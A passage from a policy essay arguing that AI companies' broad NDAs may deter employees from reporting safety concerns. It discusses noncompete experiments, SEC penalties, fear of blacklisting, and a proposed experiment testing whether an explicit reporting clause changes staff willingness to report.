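Removing the clause seems to work better than explaining it. In *Clause and Effect*, a field experiment, two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters and randomly varied whether the contract had a noncompete. Removing it increased moves between competing employers by 36% to 52%. All the contracts kept an NDA, and the researchers found no evidence that removing the noncompete led to leaks of secrets. An AI company has real secrets to protect, so it can't remove its whole NDA, but it could delete the broad parts and list what it wants to keep secret.

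The timing of a notice may matter too. Many of the recruiters seemed unaware of their noncompetes until the firm wrote to them after the job ended. An employee who read about reporting rights on the first day may have forgotten them when a lawyer's letter arrives three years later. The law could require any letter reminding someone of an NDA to state, just as prominently, which reports the NDA doesn't forbid.

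A $225,000 penalty means very little to a leading AI company. The SEC was still finding illegal clauses 13 years after it adopted its rule. Sayidali and colleagues think companies keep writing unenforceable NDAs because they work. Some companies probably do write them for that reason, though others may just be copying an old template. A modest fine should get a careless company to update its template, but a company that values its employees' silence would have to expect a much larger fine before it dropped the clause.

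Even with a perfectly drafted contract, employees can have other reasons to stay quiet. One specialist told GAO that people may expect some retaliation at work but are more afraid of being blacklisted across their whole field. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an AI safety researcher could well have the same fear, and no change to an NDA would remove it.

Researchers could test how much the contract matters with an experiment like Prescott and Starr's on AI staff. Half of the participants would read a typical NDA, and the other half would read the same NDA with a plain sentence allowing reports of danger. Both groups would then say whether they would report a weak testing environment to the attorney general. The answers would be hypothetical, and people who fear their employer may not take part. But a large difference between the groups would be a good reason to require the sentence,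 and a small one would suggest that lawmakers should worry more about retaliation and equity.
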